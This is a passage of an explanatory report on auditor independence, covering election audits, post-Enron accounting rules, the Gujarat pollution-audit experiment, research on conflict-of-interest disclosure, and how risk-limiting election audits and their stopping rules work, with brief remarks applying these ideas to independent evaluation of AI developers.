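This does not show that a reputable accounting firm would have failed, because Cyber Ninjas was not one and a partisan body had picked it. The two laboratories were closer to the neutral professionals the encyclopedia describes. They did not satisfy the Senate either, though their task was narrower and the county had hired them. Each side distrusted the outsiders the other had chosen. A firm that both sides chose together might have done better, but none took part.

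### The federal draft standards

Five years later, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission proposed national standards that would have ruled out much of what happened in Maricopa County. Under the draft, public money should pay for audits, and officials should publish each audit's cost and funding sources. Auditors might have to disclose any personal or financial ties to candidates, campaigns or voting-machine companies. Verified Voting, in its comment *Voluntary National Election Audit Standards* (2026), welcomed the draft as a clear basis for rejecting badly designed "audits".

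The draft is much more lenient about election offices that check themselves. Auditors need only keep "a degree of independence" from the work they examine. Where staffing or custody laws make complete separation impractical, officials should disclose the conflict of interest, record what they did to reduce it, and explain this to the public. This is close to the rule of necessity, with disclosure added.

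Some of the draft's suggested arrangements provide very little independence. It counts a supervisor who audits subordinates as partly independent, although the supervisor also takes the blame for their mistakes. A state office auditing a county, which the draft also suggests, is more independent. One standard is that the results should not depend solely on the chief election official, but another puts that official in charge of ordering the audit. Taken literally, the second standard would exclude any review ordered by a legislature, whether competent or not.

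At the hearing, Amanda Harlan, a county auditor who runs elections in rural Iowa, gave an example of how broad standards could still help. Iowa law already requires her to appoint a bipartisan board to audit a randomly chosen precinct, and a standard on independence might lead her to also exclude anyone who had worked at the polls in that city. But she also pointed out that such standards are weak because the official who applies them decides whether the office has met them. Lutz (2026), commenting for the campaign group Citizens' Oversight, similarly objected that the draft sets out principles without measurable procedures or tests of compliance.

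Disclosure and openness also depend on people coming to watch or ask questions. Harlan said she often conducts her audits with no observers in the room, although people who bring worries to her office tend to leave calmer once she has explained the process. Miguel Nunez, who directs Rhode Island's Board of Elections, described a sceptic who came to his office every day in 2024. She observed the risk-limiting audit, and when the counting teams were one person short, he invited her to join in. She thanked him afterwards and never came back. He took this as a sign that the office had gained some of her trust, though people also stop coming when an election is over.

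The commission does not appear to have adopted the standards. The draft still has the placeholder "X date" for the date of adoption. Public comment closed on 27 April 2026, and one of the four commissioners resigned three days later. The other three could still have adopted the standards by a unanimous vote, but they had lost their posts by 9 July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026), the agency needs the approval of three commissioners to act on such matters, and the last time all its seats were empty, it went without a quorum for about four years.

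The commissioners' seats were still vacant in October, when Stella (2026) reported in *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* that the staff could keep certifying voting machines but could not make new policy. The standards were always meant to be voluntary, so states can use the draft's wording without waiting for new commissioners.

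## Independence: who appoints and pays the auditor, and how much it matters

Accountants have dealt with interested auditors for much longer than election officials have. An accounting firm depends on fees from the companies it audits, so the profession has never required auditors to be disinterested. It limits the ties they may have with a client and tells them how to manage the ties that remain.

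Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. Independence in fact, which current codes call independence of mind, means that the auditor doesn't let outside influences affect the conclusion. It is nearly the same as impartiality. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider who knew about the auditor's ties would see no cause for doubt. Most of the rules deal with this second kind. The county official who reports the office's own mistake has independence in fact but not in appearance.

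IFAC's *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, which national accounting bodies adapt for their members, sets out a method instead of a complete list of forbidden ties. Accountants must identify threats to their judgement, evaluate how serious they are, and deal with them. The Code lists five kinds of threat.

| Threat | Why it may bend the auditor's judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
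| Self-interest | The auditor gains or loses from the finding | One client supplies a quarter of the firm's income |
| Self-review | The auditor is checking the auditor's own work | The firm designed the accounting system that produced the figures |
| Advocacy | The auditor has publicly taken the client's side | The firm has promoted the client's shares to investors |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too trusting | The lead auditor has dealt with the same finance director for 15 years |
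| Intimidation | Somebody puts pressure on the auditor | The client threatens to change firms unless the auditor accepts a figure |

The same threats arise outside accounting. An election director who audits the office's own count faces a self-review threat. So did Irregular when it helped Anthropic investigate the intrusions involving Irregular's own test environment. The chief executive of Cyber Ninjas posed an advocacy threat because he had taken a side before the Maricopa County review started. An AI developer that can cut off an evaluator's access can use that power to intimidate the evaluator.

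An accountant who finds a serious threat can remove its cause, turn down the work, or apply a safeguard. IFA's *Code of Ethics* (2020), a British professional body's version of the code, defines safeguards as actions that "effectively reduce threats to an acceptable level". For example, a partner with no connection to the client might review the audit. This method is weak because the firm itself usually decides whether a threat is acceptable, and it has a stake in deciding that it is. The international code treats a fee paid by the client as a threat in itself, but one that firms can usually manage.

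### The American rules after Enron

In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for selling it other services. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, had just tightened its rules on auditors' investments, family ties and consulting work in its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. Enron collapsed the following year, and in July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which went much further.

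The act bans an auditor from selling certain other services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, financial software design, asset valuation and internal auditing. This removes the most obvious cases of auditors reviewing their own work. It also reduces how much business an auditor could lose if reporting a fault angers the client.

The SEC also requires certain partners to leave a client's audit after five or seven consecutive years, depending on their role (*Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence*, 2003). This limits familiarity between individuals, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. A new partner who loses a client the firm has had for decades will have to explain the loss to colleagues.

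The power to hire and fire the auditor moved to the audit committee, which is made up of company directors who are not managers. Previously, the auditor's main contact was often the finance director, who had prepared the figures. The SEC wrote in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* that these committees are in a "unique position" to assure independence. They are better placed than the finance director, but they still act for the company and pay the auditor with its money, and a bad audit embarrasses directors as well as managers.

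Finally, the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation overseen by the SEC. The board inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select finished audits, mostly for risk, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board must then publish a report on each firm.

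#### Who checks the inspectors

Published inspection results have improved. In 2023, inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence for 26% of the audits they examined at the Big Four, the accounting firms that audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 5% in two years, which the firm attributed to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Such a gap means that the auditor signed off on the client's accounts without having done enough to know whether they were right. The accounts were not necessarily wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

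*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests a less flattering explanation. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. If the earlier improvement had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The article estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the drop from 20% to 8% was random, so either the audits or the inspections must have changed.

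Firms can challenge draft findings in private before the board publishes them. In 2025 the board dated all four reports the same day. In 2026 it dated Ernst & Young's two months after the first two, which might mean that the firm won some changes, though the article acknowledges that this is speculation. The law keeps the process confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a more favorable report reflects a better audit or a softer inspection.

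Other signs point to less pressure on auditors. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 audit-related enforcement actions in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five afterwards. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, as reported in Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Meanwhile, the share of inspected audits worldwide with at least one finding rose from 26% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, though regulators differ in what they count.

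The SEC also wants to narrow a post-Enron requirement that auditors give an opinion on companies' internal financial controls. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the change would exempt about 1,700 more companies. Newly listed companies, even those worth more than $1 trillion, would be exempt for five years, so the exemption could cover an AI developer that goes public. Accounting firms are fighting the proposal. They may be right about its dangers, but they also stand to lose over $400 million in fees.

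*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers a theory of why such conflicts persist. A scandal brings public attention and new rules, but the attention fades while the companies and accounting firms with money at stake keep lobbying. Inspection makes auditors less dependent on their clients' goodwill, but only as long as the inspectors' political superiors want it to.

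It is hard to tell how much the American rules improved audits, because they took effect together and applied to most listed companies at about the same time. They also left the client paying the auditor. To find out what happens when someone else pays, a regulator would have to change the arrangement for some companies and not others, ideally at random.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with factories and the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India.

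Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the regulator. The scheme was strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports. An audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row. Three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to adopt this kind of rotation after Enron, without success.

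In practice, nobody believed the reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Plants could choose lenient auditors, and auditors known for leniency got more work.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

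- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

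Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

#### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke. The back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention, since poor instruments alone would not have produced such a cluster just below the limit.

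Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings met the legal limit, while auditors reported that about 85% did. The 29-percentage-point difference is the rate of false "compliant" readings. The new system cut this rate by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at plants they were randomly assigned to than at plants that had hired them, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to file. The finding about false compliance held when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plants that did not file.

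#### What happened to the pollution

Honest reports do little for people living near a factory unless it pollutes less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) The fall was mostly in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

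The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because plants that had been far over the limit cut their pollution but stayed above it. Accurate audits probably gave plants only slightly over the limit little reason to cut pollution, because the regulator rarely threatened them with severe penalties. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

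The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the fall, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11. The researchers argued that these readings were genuine because the same plants had bad records and high readings for other pollutants.

#### Which part of the package worked

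The plants under the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The best evidence on a single part concerns the accuracy bonus, which started a year later. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling gradually during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time.

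The evidence that back-checks improved accuracy is weaker. Auditors who had recently been back-checked unexpectedly at a plant under the old system became more accurate at plants under that system. Higher pay alone was probably not enough, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant will choose a lenient one. If the regulator assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the work, the auditor will cut corners. Without back-checks, a plant can bribe even an auditor it did not choose. So the experiment supports changing who appoints and pays the auditor while also checking the auditor's work, but it does not show that central payment alone would have much effect.

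How far this applies to other audits depends on what the auditor examines. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. Valuing a bank's loans or assessing the danger posed by an AI model requires more judgement, and two honest teams might well disagree. It can take an auditor a year to understand a large company's books, which makes frequent random reassignment wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. They also warn that results might fade after two years if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

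But the incentive they studied is common. They cite research comparing two credit agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business to lose. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues expect the same leniency from auditors whom AI developers select. They think auditors appointed by a public body would have more reason to do good work, because that is how they would get reappointed.

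### Auditors who mean to be honest

The Gujarat auditors must have known that they were inventing figures. Most accountants don't do that, and might object that professional training protects them from a client's influence. In 1984, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that an auditor's duty to the public demands "total independence from the client at all times". *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, by Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein in MIT Sloan Management Review, disputed that auditors can achieve this, arguing that people close to a client's interests cannot judge the client impartially, even when they try.

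Bazerman and Loewenstein later tested this with Don Moore. They gave students the same information about a company for sale and asked them to estimate its value. Some students played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The sellers' auditors gave higher values than the buyers' auditors, as one might expect from people trying to please a client. The researchers then asked the auditors for their private opinion and offered a reward for coming close to the valuation of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors' estimates were still about 30% higher on average than those of the buyers' auditors.

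The gap remained even when honesty paid better, which suggests that the students were not only flattering their clients. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) likewise found that participants' private judgements stayed in line with their public ones despite clear incentives for objectivity, and concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

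Professionals did little better. The same group of researchers gave 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm a set of ambiguous accounting cases. The company was fictional and no money changed hands, but auditors asked to imagine that it had hired them were about 30% more likely to accept its accounts than those asked to imagine working for an outside investor.

The threat of a fine or lawsuit gives auditors a reason to report faults they have seen, but it does nothing when this kind of bias has led them to convince themselves there is no fault. Moore and colleagues call this process "moral seduction". An auditor accepts a slightly generous figure one year and uses it as the starting point for the next, never facing a choice that feels corrupt.

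The experiments leave out much that might correct this bias, such as colleagues who review the file and the memory of what happened to Arthur Andersen. Evidence from real audits is more mixed. In 2002, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied financially troubled American companies, whose auditors had to decide whether to warn that the business might fail. Auditors who earned more from selling other services to a company were no less likely to give the warning. The researchers thought fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees. However, one would expect auditors to be most careful with this warning, because the public will soon see whether the company fails, and bias is more likely to affect judgements that nobody will ever check.

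### When the auditor discloses the conflict

An auditor who can't avoid a conflict of interest can at least disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. American companies have to publish what they pay their auditors, and the draft federal standards for election audits would have let offices check their own work if they disclosed the conflict. Disclosure takes little effort, and letting readers make up their own minds seems fair.

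Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether readers can do so. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for being accurate. Each received written advice from someone who had examined the jar up close. In one group, the adviser also earned more if the estimate was accurate. In the other groups, the adviser earned more if the estimate was high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this.

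| | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser gains from accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| Adviser gains from a high estimate, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Adviser gains from a high estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

When the estimators knew about the conflict, they discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had added another $4, so the estimates still ended up higher than without disclosure. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the estimators, whom it was supposed to protect, worse off.

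Cain and colleagues gave two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects readers to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure can also make advisers feel that they have already been fair, and that readers are now responsible for what they do with a biased figure. Their follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), tested both mechanisms and found that each can make advice more biased. It also found that readers corrected better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side, but this partial remedy works only if an unbiased adviser is available.

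#### Experiments that disagree

Other researchers have found disclosure less harmful, or even useful, in conditions closer to real life. In the original experiment, advisers never had to deal with a reader who knew they exaggerated. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition would not help in the same way with audits, because the audited party chooses the auditor and may prefer a lenient one.

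Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed the disagreement, including experiments suggesting that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser's lying is unrealistically obvious. A doctor or auditor with a conflict is more likely to be sincerely mistaken, and readers find it harder to discount someone who means well. Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the reply fits the evidence that people in the auditor's role believe their biased judgements.

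Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In experiments that gave them this choice, having to disclose conflicts led some advisers to avoid them so that they would have nothing to declare. An accounting firm might likewise give up a consulting contract that would look bad in the client's annual report, but it cannot give up the audit fee as long as clients pay for audits.

Disclosure can also help people other than the ordinary reader. A regulator can disqualify an auditor whose ties are too close, and a journalist can look for a second opinion. Both need the disclosure, but they also need the power or skill to act on it.

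Gujarat is a good test of what disclosure can do by itself, because everyone involved knew about the conflict of interest. The law required plants to hire their own auditors. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator sensibly made little use of them. About a third of the readings that auditors reported as compliant were false, but knowing who had paid for the readings didn't help identify the false ones. That required measuring again at the plant.

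## Publicly checkable evidence: how an election audit can convince people who distrust the auditor

In Gujarat, the regulator still had to trust whoever took the second measurement. Election officials can remove much of that need for trust by rolling dice in public to choose which ballots to recheck, letting the losing candidate's supporters watch, and publishing enough for anyone to redo the arithmetic.

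The statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner introduced the idea of "evidence-based elections" in 2012. Appel and Stark (2020) explain in *Evidence-Based Elections* that officials should find the true winner and give voters convincing evidence that they did. An office that counts every vote correctly but leaves outsiders nothing to check does not meet this standard.

In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) are more pessimistic than the encyclopedia. They argue that people with a stake in an election cannot necessarily trust the voters, officials, equipment or software, so any observer should be able to verify the result, which requires more than letting people watch. The encyclopedia may be right that an auditor with a stake cannot settle an election by vouching for the result, but observers can rely much less on the auditor's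 word if the auditor gives them the evidence.

### Software independence

In the early 2000s, many American counties bought touchscreen voting machines that recorded votes only in computer memory. If the software miscounted, officials had no other record to check the totals against. Inspecting the software helped little, because it was millions of lines long and an inspector could not be sure that every machine used the approved version on election day.

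Rivest and Wack (2006) called a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A paperless touchscreen machine fails this test, but a scanner that counts hand-marked paper ballots passes because a hand count would expose a wrong outcome. The hand count would also supply the right outcome, so officials would not have to run the election again. Federal guidelines for voting systems adopted the principle in 2021 and extended it to hardware faults.

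In *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023), Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues restated the definition mathematically and found several gaps. One is that it does not penalize false alarms. A system that rejected every result would meet the definition because it would never miss a fault, even though it would give every losing candidate grounds for a challenge. They therefore require that an audit never reject the result of an election that ran correctly.

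The definition also depends on which checks are available. A fault that only an expensive forensic laboratory could find is not usefully detectable in a county that cannot afford the laboratory, or where the law forbids the examination. Even an affordable check may be too weak. Suppose officials publish scans of all the ballots, then compare one randomly chosen ballot with its scan. If a hacker has altered 3% of the scans, the comparison has a 3% chance of revealing the tampering. The system meets the original definition because detection is possible, so Jamroga and colleagues add a minimum probability of detection.

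For people who distrust the auditor, the most important gap in the definition of software independence is that it doesn't specify who must detect the error. Jamroga and colleagues imagine a trusted insider who counts the paper ballots in private and raises the alarm if the total differs from the machine's. This system is software-independent because the definition assumes that everything except the software works properly, but a dishonest insider could announce any result.

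Appel and Stark also consider software independence too weak and propose two further requirements. A voting system is "contestable" if it can produce public evidence that something is wrong whenever a software fault has changed the outcome. This protects the real winner from a faulty count. A system is "defensible" if officials can produce convincing public evidence for a correct outcome, whatever went wrong with the software. This protects an honest election office from false accusations.

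Cryptographers have designed systems in which voters do some of the checking. In an end-to-end verifiable election, each voter gets an encrypted copy of their vote and can look it up on a public list. Anyone can check that the announced total follows from the list. To test whether the machine encrypts votes correctly, a voter can have it encrypt several votes, cast only one, and make the machine prove what the others contain. The voter chooses which vote to cast after the machine has encrypted them all, so the machine cannot be programmed to alter only the one that counts. However, a voter who catches an error may have no way to prove it to anyone else, and Appel and Stark consider paperless versions too immature for public elections. They recommend paper ballots and a risk-limiting audit instead.

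### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

The risk limit in a risk-limiting audit is the greatest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a 5% limit, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. "Outcome" means who won, so the audit may leave small errors in the totals uncorrected.

In a hypothetical county with 100,000 paper ballots, the election director voted for the reported winner and wants the audit to go smoothly. Each step of the audit makes it harder for the director to cheat.

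The audit depends on paper ballots that the office has kept safe since election day. Staff seal the boxes, record the number on each seal, and keep at least two people with any ballots that aren't locked up or on camera. An observer can write down the seal numbers on election night and check them against the seals when the boxes come out again. This makes it harder for the director to swap in ballots that match a false count.

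Officials then carry out a compliance audit to check whether the paper is a trustworthy record of the votes. Staff compare the number of ballots cast with the number of voters who signed in, and check that the number of ballots sent to each polling place equals the total cast, spoiled and left unused. They have to count the physical paper, because relying on the machine's own figure would mean using the machine to check itself. They also review custody logs, security video, signatures on postal votes and decisions about provisional ballots. If the office publishes the records, an observer can repeat the sums and see whether anyone has added or lost a stack of ballots.

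Before choosing any ballots to examine, the office publishes its results and a ballot manifest, which lists every storage box and the number of ballots in it. These counts give each ballot a number, so if box 1 holds 301 ballots, ballot 302 is the first one in box 2. An observer can check that the list includes every box and adds up to the number of ballots cast. The director can no longer leave out an inconvenient box, or correct the totals only for the ballots that the audit will examine.

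Next, officials and observers roll dice in public, as they have in Colorado, California and Rhode Island. The digits form a seed, a starting number that a published computer program turns into a list of ballots to examine. The same seed always produces the same list, so anyone with a laptop can check it. The director cannot keep the audit from reaching a bad box, and a hacker could not have known in advance which ballots were safe to alter. The dice roll must come after the manifest, because a director who already knew the numbers could rearrange the manifest so that they pointed to harmless ballots.

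Staff then fetch each ballot on the list and read it by eye, which Appel and Stark say takes about two minutes per ballot for two or three contests. Observers need to see that it is the right ballot and how the voter marked it, so that the director cannot substitute a more convenient ballot or record a vote for the wrong candidate. Staff need to read the paper ballots rather than scanned images, because a hacked scanner could alter the images as well as the count. The company that re-analyses ballot images for Georgia, Maryland and South Carolina could miss such fraud, however independent it was.

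The last step is deciding when to stop. Under a rule published in advance, officials keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. If a full hand count gives a different result, it replaces the reported one. Observers can do the calculation themselves, so the director cannot stop early on a weak sample or dismiss a bad one as a fluke. Appel and Stark want the law to set the risk limit, because officials who choose their own have a conflict of interest.

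Appel and Stark insist that the public must be able to "verify, not merely observe" that the audit did not stop too soon. An observer may watch officials handle ballots all day without learning whether they picked the right ones.

### The arithmetic of the stopping rule

Lindeman, Stark and Yates devised one of the simplest stopping rules in *BRAVO* (2012). Suppose the office reported a 55–45 win in a two-candidate race, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for each ballot for the reported winner, which is the winner's reported share divided by one half (0.55 ÷ 0.5), and by 0.9 for each ballot for the loser (0.45 ÷ 0.5). They stop and confirm the result if the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

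If the first four ballots are for the winner, the winner, the loser and the winner, the number goes to 1.1, 1.21, 1.089 and then about 1.2. Over a longer run, the difference between a true 55–45 result and a tie becomes clear:

| Ballots drawn | Number if 55% are for the reported winner | Number if 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 600 | 20.2 | 0.05 |

The number behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the reported winner each time. If the race was really a tie, each ballot is as likely to multiply the money by 1.1 as by 0.9. These average to 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, because a higher chance would make the game worth more than $1 on average. If the reported winner actually lost, the gambler's odds are even worse. A wrong result therefore has at most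 a 5% chance of passing. If it doesn't pass, the audit continues to a full hand count.

The word "ever" in that guarantee matters when the auditor has a stake in the outcome, because in many statistical tests, someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look favorable can make weak evidence look strong. BRAVO's 5% limit already allows for a check after every ballot. Officials usually draw ballots in large batches, and *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022) presents a more efficient method for this. It proves that the method keeps to the risk limit even if an "adversarial auditor" chooses the size of each new batch after seeing the previous ones. Rhode Island tried the method on a 2021 election.

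#### How many ballots it takes

If the reported 55–45 result is exactly right, BRAVO needs about 608 ballots on average. The minimum is 32, which is enough only if every ballot drawn is for the winner. At 51–49, the multipliers are only 1.02 and 0.98, so each ballot provides much less evidence about who won, and the average rises to about 15,000. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) reports similar averages of 598 and 14,930 from 1,000 simulated audits of each race.

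The number of ballots an audit needs to sample depends much more on the margin of victory than on the number of voters. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) gives a rule of thumb in which the average sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin one fifth as large requires 25 times as many ballots. A state of ten million voters needs a sample hardly larger than a county of 100,000 does if the margin is the same. In a town with 2,000 ballots and a 51–49 result, sampling would save officials little or no work compared with counting every ballot.

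Most large contests are not that close. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected sample for 255 statewide presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median was 307 ballots per state. The number an audit actually needs varies by chance, so officials need to draw two to four times the average to have about a 90% chance of finishing after one draw. A small draw can also embarrass officials by showing the loser ahead. In a true 55–45 race, this happens about a quarter of the time with a sample of 20 ballots, which is one reason to draw several hundred before announcing anything.

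A different method, the ballot-level comparison audit, needs far fewer ballots. The office publishes the machine's reading of every ballot, and anyone can check that these readings add up to the reported result. Auditors then compare a random sample of the readings with the paper. Stark likens this to auditing an expense report by checking the addition and then some of the receipts. With a 5% risk limit and no errors in the sample, the audit needs roughly 7 ballots divided by the margin, or about 70 for the 55–45 race. For the contest for second place in California's 2018 primary for governor, Appel and Stark put the figure at about 80 ballots statewide, compared with 443 for an audit like BRAVO.

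By the same formulas, auditors could have confirmed who won Maricopa County in 2020 by checking roughly 13,000 ballots with BRAVO, or about 330 with a comparison audit if the equipment allowed it, instead of the 2.1 million that Cyber Ninjas' workers counted.

The saving makes votes harder to keep secret and the audit more complex. On a ballot with many contests, a vote buyer can tell someone to mark an unusual pattern, then look for that pattern in the published readings. Many machines also cannot link each reading to a particular piece of paper. Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020) rates comparison audits as the easiest for the public to watch while staff interpret the ballots, but harder to verify than audits like BRAVO.

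If an election office exaggerates the winner's lead, the audit is no more likely to confirm a wrong outcome, but it may have to check many more ballots. When Stark simulated a race reported as 60–40 that was really 55–45, some audits using the BRAVO method went past 10 million ballots. In practice, officials would give up and do a full hand count. Stark's newer method, ALPHA, adjusts its estimate of the winner's share as ballots are checked, and needed 737 to 898 ballots on average, depending on its settings.

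### Auditors who cannot dictate the result

Mark Lindeman, who helped devise BRAVO, argued in Verified Voting's April 2026 comment on the federal draft standards that suspicion of auditors' motives has "less bite" when they clearly cannot dictate the outcome. Besides random draws and counters who do not know the expected totals, he pointed to dividing the batches among several counting teams, which makes it harder for any one team to influence the result. But Verified Voting warned that some supposedly random sampling methods do not produce fair samples, so officials cannot assume a method is fair just because it is called random.

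This argument helps explain why an election office can reasonably run its own risk-limiting audit. Wisconsin Election Integrity's *An Illustrated Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* notes that the responsible officials do the audit as part of certifying the election, and suggests that "risk-limiting reconciliation" would have been a better name. A review by outsiders after certification could be more independent, but would come too late to stop the wrong winner from being certified.

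Reading a ballot also leaves little room for the unconscious bias that affects accountants, because two honest people will nearly always agree about which oval a voter filled in. When Minnesota recounted its 2008 U.S. Senate race, only about 1 in 10,000 of the 2.4 million votes was too ambiguous for the state board to interpret.

Lindeman's argument is weaker for the parts of the process that only officials can see. For example, an official who cannot influence the dice may still have had the keys to the ballot storeroom for two weeks.

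### Where the method falls short

#### Custody

A risk-limiting audit checks the reported outcome against the paper ballots, so it cannot correct for ballots that are wrong. If someone replaced enough ballots after an honest machine count, the audit might lead to a full hand count that put the wrong candidate in office. The compliance audit therefore comes first. If it finds that the election office cannot account for the ballots, an honest office has to admit that it cannot prove who won. In 2017, Bernhard and colleagues judged that no American state had adequate rules for preserving its paper ballots and showing that it had done so.

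#### Machine-marked ballots

Many voters make their choices on a touchscreen, and a machine prints the ballot. The printed ballot is a good record of those choices only if voters check it. In a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee, 47% of voters did not look at their printed ballots at all. The others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, although the ballot had 18 contests. In an experiment with real voters in a mock election, the machine changed one vote on every ballot, and only 7% noticed.

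Appel and Stark considered a machine hacked to steal 5% of the votes in a contest. If 7% of voters caught the change and corrected it, the machine would still steal 4.65%, enough to turn a 52–48 win into a loss. About 1 voter in 285 would complain, but officials could not tell whether the machine had changed the vote or the voter was mistaken or lying, so they would be unlikely to cancel the election. A later hand count would confirm the stolen votes. Appel and Stark therefore recommend hand-marked ballots for everyone able to use them.

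Such a system can still be software-independent, because some voters detected the fault. This is a practical example of the gap that Jamroga and colleagues found, since it matters whether the person who detects a fault can prove it to others.

#### Contests that nobody audits

Confirming the result of one race gives little evidence about the others on the same ballot. If officials choose which contests to audit, they could avoid those they don't want examined, and a hacker who knew their habits could target the contests they usually leave out. Appel and Stark want the choice to be partly random, so that every contest has some chance of being audited.

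#### Observers

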